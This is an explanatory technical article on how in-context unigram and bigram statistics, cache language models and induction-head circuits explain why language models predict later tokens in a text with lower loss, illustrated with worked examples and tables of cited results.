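# In-context unigram and bigram statistics as a source of lower loss on later tokens

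## Why later tokens are easier to predict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, given the tokens before it, which are called the context. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the context varies from one text to another.

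Loss measures how badly a prediction went. The loss on one token, also called surprisal, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one given 1/100 has a loss of 4.6. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 65,536 would have a loss of 11.1 nats on each token.

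Averaging the loss at one position over many texts gives the per-position loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write it as

L_n = −E[log p(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n)],

the expected loss on a token that has n tokens before it. The usual training loss is the plain average of L_n over all n. No model can push L_n below the conditional entropy H_n, which is the uncertainty that would remain for a predictor that knew the true probabilities of the language and had the same n tokens to go on.

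### The falling curve

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss falls roughly as a power law in token position, so each doubling of the context removes a similar fraction of the loss that more context could still remove. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the early part of the curve and found exponents of 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. A doubling therefore removes about a fifth of this removable loss for the stories and a sixth for the articles.

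In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models over web pages and found that the loss was still falling around 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, into the text. On poems, the loss seems to level off. Images do not follow the pattern. According to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a model that predicts a picture pixel by pixel has its highest losses on the first pixels and near the center. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the data.

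Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a well-trained model's average loss cannot rise at later positions if the data is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading. A predictor with n + 1 preceding tokens can ignore the most distant one, so on average it does at least as well as a predictor with only the nearest n. Because the data is stationary, predicting from the nearest n tokens is the same problem as predicting one position earlier. Hence H_{n+1} ≤ H_n, where H_n is the model's average loss given n preceding tokens.

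Real documents are not stationary, but the evidence suggests that words near the end are not inherently easier to predict. In 2002, Genzel and Charniak found that a model given only a short window of preceding words became more uncertain over the course of a document, and *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) replicated this result. If later words are harder for a model with a short context but easier for a language model with a longer one, the improvement has to come from the more distant context.

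### The in-context learning score

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, summarized the curve with one number, the in-context learning score. Here it is the average loss at token 50 minus the average loss at token 500, so a positive score means that later tokens are easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their improvements are negative. They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily". Token 500 is near the end of a 512-token context, and token 50 is near the start but late enough for the text to have revealed basic facts such as its language and document type. Choosing other positions did not change their conclusions. More recent work often averages over small windows to reduce noise. For example, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*,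 use positions 40–60 and 490–510.

Olsson and colleagues found a score of roughly 0.4 nats in trained models with more than one layer. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric mean. The score hardly differs between a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The large model is better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not measure.

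Another reason to read the score with care is that it is a difference between two losses, so it can grow because the early loss is higher or because the later loss is lower. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a "looped" one, which runs some of its layers twice. The looped model's loss fell more after token 50 but was still higher at the end of the context, because it had started higher.

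Olsson and colleagues concede that their measure "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest". Anything that makes token 500 easier to predict than token 50 adds to the score, so a drop of 0.4 nats could come from recognizing a repeated sentence or merely from having a better idea of which words the writer uses. The score also doesn't measure few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of worked examples in the prompt, although many writers call that in-context learning too. Kapl and colleagues treat few-shot learning and the drop in loss as related but distinct.

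### Counting in the corpus and counting in the context

The simplest things that could lower the loss are counts of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A single token is a unigram and a pair is a bigram. A unigram predictor gives each token a probability equal to its frequency, regardless of order. A bigram predictor gives each token a probability based on how often it has followed the current token.

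Unigram and bigram frequencies can be counted over the whole training set (corpus statistics) or within the current text (in-context statistics). Training stores corpus statistics in the weights, and they are the same for every text, while in-context statistics start from zero with each new text. For example, thousands of surnames follow "Mr" in the corpus, each of them rarely, but in the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows it almost every time.

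In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) used artificial data to separate bigrams shared by all sequences from bigrams specific to one. They generated sequences of characters from the bigram frequencies of Shakespeare, except that in each sequence a few trigger characters were always followed by a particular character, chosen anew for that sequence. A model can learn the Shakespeare bigrams during training, but it can only learn which characters follow the triggers from the context.

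A fixed table of corpus bigrams is as useful at token 50 as at token 500, so it contributes nothing to the in-context learning score, which is the difference in loss between those two positions. The same is true of corpus trigram and 5-gram tables, which use only the previous two and four tokens.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, showed that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that language models assign to words: the word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They counted n-grams over the training corpora and took their test words from single sentences, so only the similarity measure draws on the particular context. The result is therefore about what models have stored from training, and it doesn't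 address whether counting within the context explains why loss is lower at token 500 than at token 50.

### Attention and the induction head

The best-known explanation of the gain involves attention. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, use attention to move information between positions. For the current position, an attention head computes a set of weights, summing to one, over that position and all earlier ones. The head then mixes the information at those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to what the model has computed for the current position.

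Suppose "Mr Dursley" occurs early in a text and "Mr" has just appeared again. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Dursley". A previous-token head has already copied into each position the identity of the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" contains the information that the previous token was "Mr". At the second "Mr", an induction head attends mostly to positions that contain this information and raises the probability of the token there, "Dursley". This works even if the name never appeared in training, which is why Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where corpus statistics don't help.

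Induction heads can make predictions worse when a pattern breaks. In the first paragraph of Harry Potter, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and Olsson and colleagues observed that models became worse at predicting "Potter" there after they developed induction heads.

### What could lower the loss

Induction is only one candidate. An invented passage helps to tell the others apart, with every word and punctuation mark treated as one token:

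> Captain Orlu brought the ferry into Skarholm an hour late. The notice on the pier said: no dogs, no bicycles, no unpaid crates. Captain Orlu had eleven unpaid crates. The clerk, in spite of the rain, walked down the gangway to count them, and then Captain Orlu offered him a drink. Nobody in Skarholm refuses a drink. The clerk pointed at the notice and read it aloud: no dogs, no bicycles, no unpaid crates.

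A model can predict "of" in "in spite of" from the two preceding words and a corpus statistic. A longer local window of this kind helps greatly at the very start of a text, where the second token has only one token before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* illustrates how much short patterns matter there. On very early tokens, modest models with a context of only eight tokens could beat the largest models trained on 1,024. A window of eight or even twenty tokens is full well before token 50, and the remaining gains come from long grammatical links, such as a parenthesis that closes after a hundred words.

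"Gangway" has not occurred before, so word counts from the passage can't favor it. "Ferry" and "pier" make it likely because they indicate the topic. Riechers and colleagues describe a hierarchy of things that context can reveal, from language through genre and author to attitude. Some of these, especially language, are settled by token 50, while a writer's habits may take much longer to show. Scheibner and colleagues consider whether this could explain the whole loss curve. In this account, each text draws its words from one of many "bags", and a longer context identifies the bag more precisely. They note that the long decline in loss would then require words from a single bag to be very predictable, with at most a few bits of uncertainty per word. Such a bag would have to be far narrower than an ordinary topic.

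The second "Skarholm" follows "in", and the only earlier "in" was followed by "spite", so in-context bigram statistics would predict the wrong word. The earlier appearance of "Skarholm" still helps. If the name occurs once in ten million tokens of the corpus, a predictor that relied on corpus frequency would have a loss of 16 nats on it. Here the name is one of the 63 tokens so far, so a predictor that used this in-context unigram frequency, which doesn't depend on word order, would have a loss of about 4 nats.

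Riechers and colleagues give an example in which loss falls through counting alone. Each sequence consists of flips of one coin, whose bias varies from sequence to sequence. Only the number of heads and tails matters, not their order. When the bias can take very many values, the excess loss over a predictor that knows the bias is about 1/(2n) nats after n flips, or 0.01 nats at position 50 and 0.001 at position 500. This gain is tiny, but a coin has only one unknown frequency, while a vocabulary has tens of thousands.

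By the third "Captain", "Orlu" has followed both earlier instances. The in-context unigram frequency of "Orlu" is 2 in 55, which gives a loss of 3.3 nats. Its in-context bigram frequency after "Captain" is 2 in 2, which gives a loss of zero, although a sensible predictor would reserve some probability for a new name. Because "Orlu" is so rare in the corpus, most of the reduction in loss relative to its corpus frequency comes from the unigram count, and the bigram count adds the rest.

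Before the last "unpaid", the passage has five completed pairs that begin with "no": two with "dogs", two with "bicycles" and one with "unpaid". Bigram counts therefore give the right word a probability of only 1/5. A predictor that matched the longer stretch "bicycles, no" would find a single earlier occurrence and copy the word that followed it. This inductive copying of longer passages can reduce the loss on whole sentences to almost zero when a text repeats them.

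### Where counting and induction overlap

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads produce most of the gain between tokens 50 and 500, chiefly because this gain jumps from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 at the point in training where those heads form. It is still unclear how much of the gain could come from in-context unigram and bigram statistics, which are much simpler than copying whole passages.

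Different statistics can lead to the same prediction. To show how induction heads are useful, Riechers and colleagues made up a toy corpus with two kinds of text, one about Mr Dursley and one about Mr Wonka. After one mention of the name, a good model predicts it with confidence whenever "Mr" returns. The model can base this prediction on an in-context bigram, the fact that the name followed "Mr" earlier in the text. It can also make the same prediction by combining a corpus bigram with an in-context unigram. In that case, the weights store the fact that "Mr" precedes one of two names, and a count of the tokens that have occurred identifies which.

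The main difficulty, though, is how the terms are defined. In-context unigram frequencies need no induction head, since a single head can produce them by spreading its weight evenly over all earlier tokens and copying what it finds. But *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) describes an induction head that computes in-context bigram frequencies by using every earlier occurrence of the current token. At the last "no" in the passage above, it would divide its weight equally among the five tokens that came after "no" and return 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which are the bigram frequencies of the context. Bigram statistics are thus the quantity that the induction head computes, so evidence for one need not be evidence against the other.

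The share attributed to "simple statistics" therefore depends on what the term covers. If it covers only order-free frequencies, everything that involves a repeated pair counts as induction. If it also includes bigram counts, part of what induction heads do counts as simple statistics. Induction then still includes copying longer passages and the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues suspect in large models. In this looser matching, which counting literal pairs would not produce, a head responds to a token similar to the current one, such as the same word in another language.

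## Tracking which tokens have already appeared

In-context unigram frequencies can lower the loss only if a text's word frequencies differ from those of the corpus. These differences can be very large. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) gives the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words in the Wikipedia article on tigers but only 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. A predictor that used the article's frequency would have a loss of 3.6 nats on each "tiger", compared with 10.2 nats for one that used the corpus frequency.

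### Word burstiness

Researchers call this tendency of words to cluster in certain documents burstiness. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), Church measured it by splitting Associated Press newswire articles in half and checking which words appeared in each half. Of 78,487 articles from 1990, 1,143 had "hostages" in the first half, and 638 of these (56%) had it again in the second. Of the articles without it in the first half, only 0.7% had it in the second. The table gives the same percentages for other words.

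| Word | Chance of appearing in the second half, all articles | If it appeared in the first half | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.8% | 71% | 0.3% |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% | 0.7% |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 0.9% |
| John | 6.8% | 18% | 5.9% |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 1.6% |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but an earlier occurrence raises the chance of "Kennedy" more than twentyfold and that of "except" only threefold. The increase is largest for distinctive surnames and technical terms, and much smaller for ordinary first names, such as "John", and function words, such as "except".

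If an article mentioned Noriega with probability p and mentions were independent, it would mention him twice with probability about p², or 0.00004 for p = 0.006. Church found a probability of about 0.75p, or 0.0045, which is more than 100 times higher. How common a word is strongly affects the chance that it appears in an article, but barely affects the chance that it appears again once it has appeared, so one occurrence raises the probability of a rare word the most. In 1990, for example, "Aristide" appeared in the second half of 0.06% of all articles, but in the second half of 90% of the articles that had it in the first half.

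Some of this could be due to topic, since an article about peace talks would probably use the word "peace" later even if it had not done so yet. To check, Church used the first half of each article as a search query and collected the words of the most similar articles. In 1991, "peace" appeared in the second half of 0.9% of articles if it was neither in the first half nor among the collected words, 6% if it was only among the collected words, and 50% if it was in the first half. An earlier occurrence of a word is thus much better evidence that it will appear later than a related topic is, at least when relatedness is measured with a search engine of that period.

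These are the chances that half an article contains a word, but a language model needs the probability that the word comes next. If the second half is 250 words long, a 71% chance of at least one more "Noriega" means a probability of roughly 0.5% at each word. Without the earlier mention, the probability would be about 0.003% in an average article. The difference lowers the loss by around 5 nats each time the name appears again.

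### Cache language models

A cache language model exploits burstiness by mixing a fixed model with counts over the recent text. Kuhn proposed the idea in 1988, for speech recognition. In its plainest form, the probability of a word w is

P(w) = (1 − λ) · P_model(w) + λ · count(w) / n,

where n is the number of words in the cache, count(w) is how many of them are w, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, often about 0.1.

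In the ferry passage above, "Skarholm" has occurred once in 63 tokens when it is about to appear again. Suppose that the fixed model uses only its corpus frequency, one in ten million. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 1/63 ≈ 0.0016,

and the loss falls from 16.1 nats to 6.4. Nearly all of the new probability comes from the cache, so it would hardly matter if the name were ten times rarer still.

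The cache raises the loss on some other tokens. "Gangway" has not occurred before, so it keeps only 90% of its probability from the fixed model, and its loss rises by 0.1 nats. The drop in loss on one "Skarholm" offsets the increase on about 92 such tokens. The loss can also rise on a token that has occurred, because the cache helps only if the token's frequency in the text so far exceeds its probability from the fixed model. When "the" comes up before "gangway", it accounts for 3 of the 46 tokens so far, or 6.5%. If the fixed model gave it a probability of 0.5 after "walked down", the mixture lowers this to 0.46 and adds 0.09 nats to the loss.

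Most work on caches reports perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a fall in perplexity from A to B lowers the loss by ln(A/B) nats per word. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, added caches to n-gram models of business news and, in one comparison, cut perplexity by about 7.8%, or 0.08 nats. Iyer and Ostendorf had earlier reported a cut of 16.7%, or 0.18 nats, with a very similar cache that left out the most common words. Their fixed model was much weaker, with a perplexity of 211 against Goodman's 95, which may have left more room for the cache to help. Goodman also found that a trigram cache, which counts what has followed the last two words within the article, helped almost twice as much as a cache of single words, so even with these simple models a good part of the benefit of recent text depended on word order.

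Verwimp, Pelemans and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Weighted Neural Cache Language Models for ASR*, added a plain cache of 2,000 words to an LSTM, the leading type of language model before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its hidden state. On WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, the cache lowered perplexity from 98.1 to 83.8, or by 0.16 nats. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 11.6%, or 0.12 nats, but these perplexities imply 14.6%.) The gains were much smaller on newspaper text. WikiText suits caches well because its creators wanted text with many long-range dependencies.

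Function words again gained little. Verwimp and colleagues explain that a verb such as "believe" makes "in" more likely, but several earlier uses of "in" don't. When they kept 222 very common words out of the cache and gave the cache more weight on words concentrated in few documents, the gain rose to 0.22 nats, even though the excluded words make up more than half of the test text.

### Caches that also match the context

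The best-known gains come from Grave and colleagues, who also worked with LSTMs. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper articles, their cache lowered perplexity from 82.3 to 72.1, which reduced loss by 0.13 nats. On WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 48.7 to 40.8, or by 0.18 nats.

These figures do not measure word counts alone. The cache stores every word together with the hidden state from just before it, and then compares the stored states with the current one:

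P_cache(w) ∝ Σ exp(θ h_t · h_i).

Here h_t is the current hidden state, and the sum runs over the earlier places i where w came next. If θ is zero, every place counts equally and the result is a plain unigram cache. If θ is positive, places with a similar context count for more. Verwimp and colleagues observed that, in an article about the Chinese poet Du Fu, such a cache gives "Fu" a much higher probability after "Du" than a plain one does. An induction head would also predict "Fu" after "Du".

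The weakness of caching is clearest on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels in which the task is to predict the last word. In the development set, over 83% of passages contain the answer earlier in the text, and Grave and colleagues' cache reduced the loss by 3.4 nats. In a control set, only 14% of passages contain the answer earlier, and the same cache increased the loss by 0.3 nats.

Verwimp and colleagues tested both kinds of cache on the same LSTMs, so their results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from counting and how much from matching. With 2,000 words, the matching cache lowered the loss by 0.34 nats and the plain cache by 0.16. Lengthening the cache from 100 words to 2,000 added about 0.16 nats to the matching cache's gain but only 0.05 to the plain cache's. The best plain cache of 2,000 words also discounted older words steeply, halving their weight every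 139 words.

This matters for the in-context learning score, which measures the benefit of going from 50 tokens of context to 500. If plain counts provide most of their benefit within about a hundred words, they can't add much after that. But the LSTM figures probably understate how much counting helps, because the hidden state already contains some information about recent words and the cache can only add what is missing.

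### Why caches add little to transformers

A cache that matches contexts barely improves a transformer. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added one to a 247-million-parameter transformer, which lowered its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 18.27. This reduced the loss by 0.02 nats, compared with 0.18 nats when Grave and colleagues added a cache to an LSTM on the same data. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest this is probably because attention can already learn to look up earlier words.

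*Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation* (2022) also reports a gain of 0.02 nats from adding a cache to a finished transformer, and 0.05 nats from training the transformer with a memory of the local text. *Neural Language Modeling With Implicit Cache Pointers* (2020) reports a larger gain of 0.09 nats for a transformer on Wall Street Journal text, but that model learned to point to recent words during training. So the transformers in these experiments did not use recent words perfectly, but they had far less left to gain than LSTMs did.

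The 0.02 nats gained from a cache reflect only what the transformer does not already capture about repeated words, so the small gain does not show that repetition matters little to it. These transformers are also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may gain even less from a cache.

### How one attention layer can count

A single attention head can do roughly what a plain cache does. Before the first layer, the model represents each position by a vector that identifies its token. The head scores each of the n positions so far, and if the scores are equal, each position gets an attention weight of 1/n.

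The head then multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix and adds up the results using these weights. Suppose that training has made this a copying matrix, so that attending fully to a token would raise the logit of that same token by c and leave the others alone. Logits are the raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, that the model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. A token w that has occurred k times receives c/n from each of its k positions, so

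logit(w) = base(w) + c · k/n,

where base(w) comes from the rest of the model, for example from corpus bigrams. The last term is the in-context unigram frequency multiplied by a constant.

A counting head needs only the token at each position, which is available from the start, so one layer is enough. An induction head, by contrast, relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Small transformers trained on artificial Markov chains learn a counting solution, going through a stage of predicting from unigram frequencies before they use bigrams.

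A cache adds to a token's probability in proportion to its count, while the head adds to the token's logit, which multiplies its probability by e^(ck/n) before rescaling. With c = 100 and the 63 tokens before the second "Skarholm", this factor is 4.9 for a token that has occurred once, 117 for "Orlu", which has occurred three times, and 2,800 for the comma, which has occurred five times. To reproduce the cache, the logit would have to grow with the logarithm of the count. A weighted average can't produce that growth, although later layers could reshape the result.

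Multiplying also has an advantage. The plain cache adds the same 0.0016 to the probability of "Skarholm" after any word, even where a place name would be ungrammatical. The head also raises the logit by the same amount everywhere, but this multiplies base(w), so where the name was almost impossible, it stays almost impossible. The prediction can therefore reflect both grammar and in-context frequency, even though the head's output doesn't depend on word order.

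Such a head would boost commas and function words most, though their counts are the least informative. The head can give these tokens low scores so that most of its attention goes to names and other distinctive words. This is the same remedy as keeping common words out of a cache. Scores can also depend on position, so the head can favor recent text, and both adjustments fit in one layer.

Other limits are harder to remove. Counts are misleading when a text changes subject. Church's method did badly on articles that summarized the day's news, because their second halves covered different stories from their first. A token can also be unlikely to appear twice in a row, as few sentences contain "the the". If c is negative, the circuit makes tokens less likely the more often they have occurred. Researchers have found heads in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that suppress tokens already in the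 context. The effect of a repeated token on the final prediction therefore depends on both the heads that raise its probability and the heads that lower it.

### Frequency estimation in pretrained models

One layer can count, but models trained on ordinary text may not do it well. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested this with biased coins, where the right answer can be calculated. They gave each model a list of earlier results, introduced by a phrase such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities it gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next result. They used several open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

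Without any earlier flips, all the models favored heads. Stating the coin's bias in words had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Examples worked better, and three flips were enough to bring Llama's predictions significantly closer to the true bias. Even after 100 flips, though, they did not fully match it. Within the Pythia family, size made no clear difference to how much examples helped, and the largest model was often slightly worse than the smaller ones. This would make sense if the estimate came from a mechanism simple enough for the smallest model to learn.

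Gupta and colleagues also examined how much weight the models give old flips. They generated sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They compared the models with a counter that multiplies its existing counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1, all flips count equally, as they do in unigram statistics. The best fits ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained Gemma 2 to 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral. The total weight on past flips approaches 1/(1 − γ), so these values correspond to a memory of 1.4 to 11 flips.

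If models had this short a memory for everything, tracking frequencies would contribute nothing to the in-context learning score, because a counter that keeps only the last 11 flips is about as accurate after 50 flips as after 500. But forgetting helps in this experiment, since old flips are misleading once the coin has changed. A model might well use a longer memory for a coin that stays the same.

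The attention measurements are also hard to reconcile with a simple counting head. In similar sequences, the total attention on a group of flips was almost uncorrelated with prediction accuracy (R = 0.02 for one group and −0.03 for the other). A few heads could still be counting, because a total over many heads might hide their contribution.

Coin flips also differ from text in that "heads" and "tails" are both common words, and both usually appear within a few flips. After that, the model can only refine its estimate of two frequencies. In a document, much of the benefit comes from learning that a rare word occurs at all. The cache gained almost 10 nats on "Skarholm" from a single earlier occurrence, 57 tokens back. A short memory for coin flips is therefore weak evidence about how long a model keeps track of a name.

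## From counting what follows a token to copying it

One layer is enough to count tokens regardless of order, but counting what has followed a particular token requires two layers. Bietti and colleagues found that, after a trigger character's first occurrence in their Shakespeare sequences, a two-layer transformer predicted the character that follows it with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

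### The two layers step by step

Edelman and colleagues hand-constructed weights that let two layers output in-context bigram frequencies. Let x_1, …, x_n be the tokens so far, where x_n is the current token. At first, the vector at each position j contains only the identity of x_j, with room for more information.

In the first layer, the head scores positions only by distance, giving c to the previous position and 0 to all others. It exponentiates these scores and rescales the results to sum to one to get attention weights, so for large c nearly all the attention goes to the previous position. The head then copies the previous token into the unused part of the current position's vector, so position j contains both x_j and x_{j−1}.

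The second layer compares the current token with the copied token at each position. Position j gets a score of c if x_{j−1} = x_n and 0 otherwise. If m positions match, each gets a weight of 1/m when c is large, and the rest get almost nothing. The head then adds up the tokens at the matching positions using these weights, which gives

P(w) = (number of positions j with x_{j−1} = x_n and x_j = w) / m.

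The numerator is the number of times w has followed the current token, and m is the number of times any token has followed it. Their ratio is the in-context bigram frequency.

This circuit never stores a count. If "crates" followed "unpaid" in three cases out of four, "crates" receives a weight of 1/4 three times. The output therefore doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A token gets a probability of 1 whether it followed the current token one time out of one or 100 times out of 100.

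If the current token is new, no position matches, so all scores are equal and the head averages over the whole context. In this construction, its output is the unigram frequencies. Trained heads often behave differently. According to the original description of induction heads, in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread, heads that find no match attend to a special token at the start of the text and add nothing to the prediction.

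Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, arrived at the same circuit by training a simplified two-layer transformer with very few parameters on Markov chains, which are sequences where the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Two parameters came to dominate. One sets how strongly the first layer favors the previous position, and the other sets how strongly the second layer favors positions whose copied token matches the current one. The model predicts unigram frequencies when both are zero and bigram frequencies when both are large.

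### Three predictors called induction

Researchers also use "induction" for predictors that don't average. Olsson and colleagues introduce the induction head as a circuit that finds what came after the current token "last time", which suggests copying from the latest match. Their formal definition refers to "current and/or recent tokens" and doesn't specify what a head should do when several matches are followed by different tokens. Other work describes copying the token after the longest match, which is the earlier place where the longest run of preceding tokens agrees with the most recent ones.

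The three differ on the sequence A B A C A B A. The current token is the last A, and the earlier As were followed by B, C and B.

- Averaging over all matches gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3.
- Copying from the latest match gives B with certainty, because B followed the most recent earlier A.
- Copying after the longest match gives C with certainty, because the last three tokens, A B A, also opened the sequence, and C came next.

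Which of these works best depends on the text. If the writer is repeating the phrase "A B A C", only the longest match leads to the right token. In a Markov chain, the longer match is a coincidence, and all three tokens that followed A are equally good evidence. The latest match is the best guide when usage has changed within the text, for example when a story has moved on to a different captain.

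A head that passes the usual tests for induction heads could be either averaging or copying, because both give the same answer when a token's earlier occurrences all have the same successor. Olsson and colleagues repeat random tokens in the same order, so this is nearly always true in their test. Bietti and colleagues design each trigger to have a single successor.

### Heads that match more than one token

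Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found heads that average over longer matches. They trained transformers on strings from randomly generated artificial languages, with a different language in each context. Each language had a few hidden states, and the current state determined which symbols could come next.

In a transformer with eight layers of one head each, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. Applied in sequence, they gave each position the identities of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. When a context ended in "nh", for example, it attended to all the symbols that had come after "nh". Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head. If it attends to these tokens equally, it outputs in-context trigram frequencies the same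 way the two-layer circuit outputs bigram frequencies.

The models' predictions also resembled those of n-gram counters. Akyürek and colleagues measured the total variation distance between predictions, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of trigram counting and 0.36 from the true probabilities of the language. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only the unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies of the context and learned to combine them. A two-layer transformer was slightly closer to bigram counting (0.20) than to trigram counting (0.25).

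Akyürek and colleagues then built such heads into models with 340 million parameters and trained them on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. The built-in heads attended evenly to all matches of the last one, two or three tokens. In a transformer, they lowered perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82, which is a drop in loss of 0.07 nats. Adding a cache to an already trained transformer lowered the loss by less, 0.02 nats, but this model had the heads throughout training. The improvement suggests that a transformer of this size, trained this briefly, doesn't fully learn to count n-grams on its own.

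A comparison in GLA, a model that keeps a running memory of fixed size, separates bigrams from longer matches. Heads that matched a single token lowered the loss by only 0.007 nats. Replacing some of them with heads that matched two or three tokens increased the gain to 0.027 nats. GLA was therefore mostly missing the longer matches, perhaps because it already captured most of what bigram counts offer. There is no such comparison for the transformer.

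### Soft matching

All of these constructions treat a match as all or nothing. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what the circuit computes when the matching scores are moderate. If it matches only the current token, the prediction is

P(w) = (e^κ/V + e^β · M(w) + R(w)) / (e^κ + e^β · M + R).

M(w) is the number of times w has followed the current token, and R(w) is the number of times w has followed any other token. M and R are their sums over all w, and V is the vocabulary size. A matching position has weight e^β, and every other position has weight 1. The formula leaves out the first token of the text because it has no predecessor.

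The terms with κ come from a beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker placed before every text. The head can give this marker a fixed amount of attention, which raises the scores of all tokens equally. This acts as a pseudo-count, as if every token in the vocabulary had followed the current one a few extra times, and it keeps every probability above zero.

Without the marker, the formula is a mixture of two familiar predictors:

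P(w) = λ · (bigram frequency of w) + (1 − λ) · (unigram frequency of w),

λ = (e^β − 1)M / ((e^β − 1)M + n),

where n = M + R is the number of positions counted. Designers of n-gram models have long mixed frequencies in this way, a technique known as Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, but with mixing weights set in advance. Here the weight on the bigram frequency grows with the number of matches, so 100 matches count for more than one. This repairs the defect of the all-or-nothing circuit, which treated them alike.

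### Seven tokens, five predictions

In A B A C A B A, six positions have a predecessor, and they contain three As, two Bs and one C. The two Bs and the C follow an A, which is also the current token, so their positions match. With e^β = 9, each matching position has weight 9 and each of the other three has weight 1, so B gets probability 18/30, C gets 9/30 and A gets 3/30. The table compares these probabilities with those of the other predictors, leaving out the pseudo-count.

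| Predictor | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Loss if B comes next | Loss if C comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram frequencies (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| Soft matching (e^β = 9) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Bigram frequencies (β very large) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Copying the latest match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Copying after the longest match | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 0 |

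Raising β lowers the loss on B and C, which have both followed A, and raises it on A, which has never followed itself. If A comes next, the loss is 0.69 nats at β = 0, 2.30 nats at e^β = 9, and infinite for pure bigram frequencies.

A usable copying head would have to leave some probability for tokens other than the one it copies. Suppose it gives B 90% after A and splits the rest evenly between A and C. Its loss is 0.11 nats if B comes next and 3.0 if C does. If B follows A two-thirds of the time and C follows it one-third, the head's average loss is 1.07 nats, compared with 0.64 for predicting from bigram frequencies. Copying works well only when one successor is much more likely than the others.

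Changing β alone never produces the last two rows, but small additions to the circuit do. To copy the latest match, the second layer has to favor recent positions. If β is very large and attention halves with every step back, the probability of B rises from 0.67 to 0.81, and with a steeper decline it approaches 1. D'Angelo and colleagues give all usable positions the same positional score, and in the simplified model that Gibson and colleagues trained, the preference for recent positions also stayed at zero. This is expected because old matches in a Markov chain are as informative as recent ones.

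To approach the longest match, the first layer needs another head to copy the token from two steps back. Each position then has a weight of e^β if one of the two tokens before it matches its counterpart in the last two tokens, and e^2β if both match. With e^β = 9, the C has a weight of 81 because it followed "B A", as the next token will. The later B followed "C A" and has a weight of 9, and the three As have a weight of 1 each. The earlier B is excluded because only one token precedes it. C now gets a probability of 0.87, which approaches 1 as β grows, and B gets 0.10.

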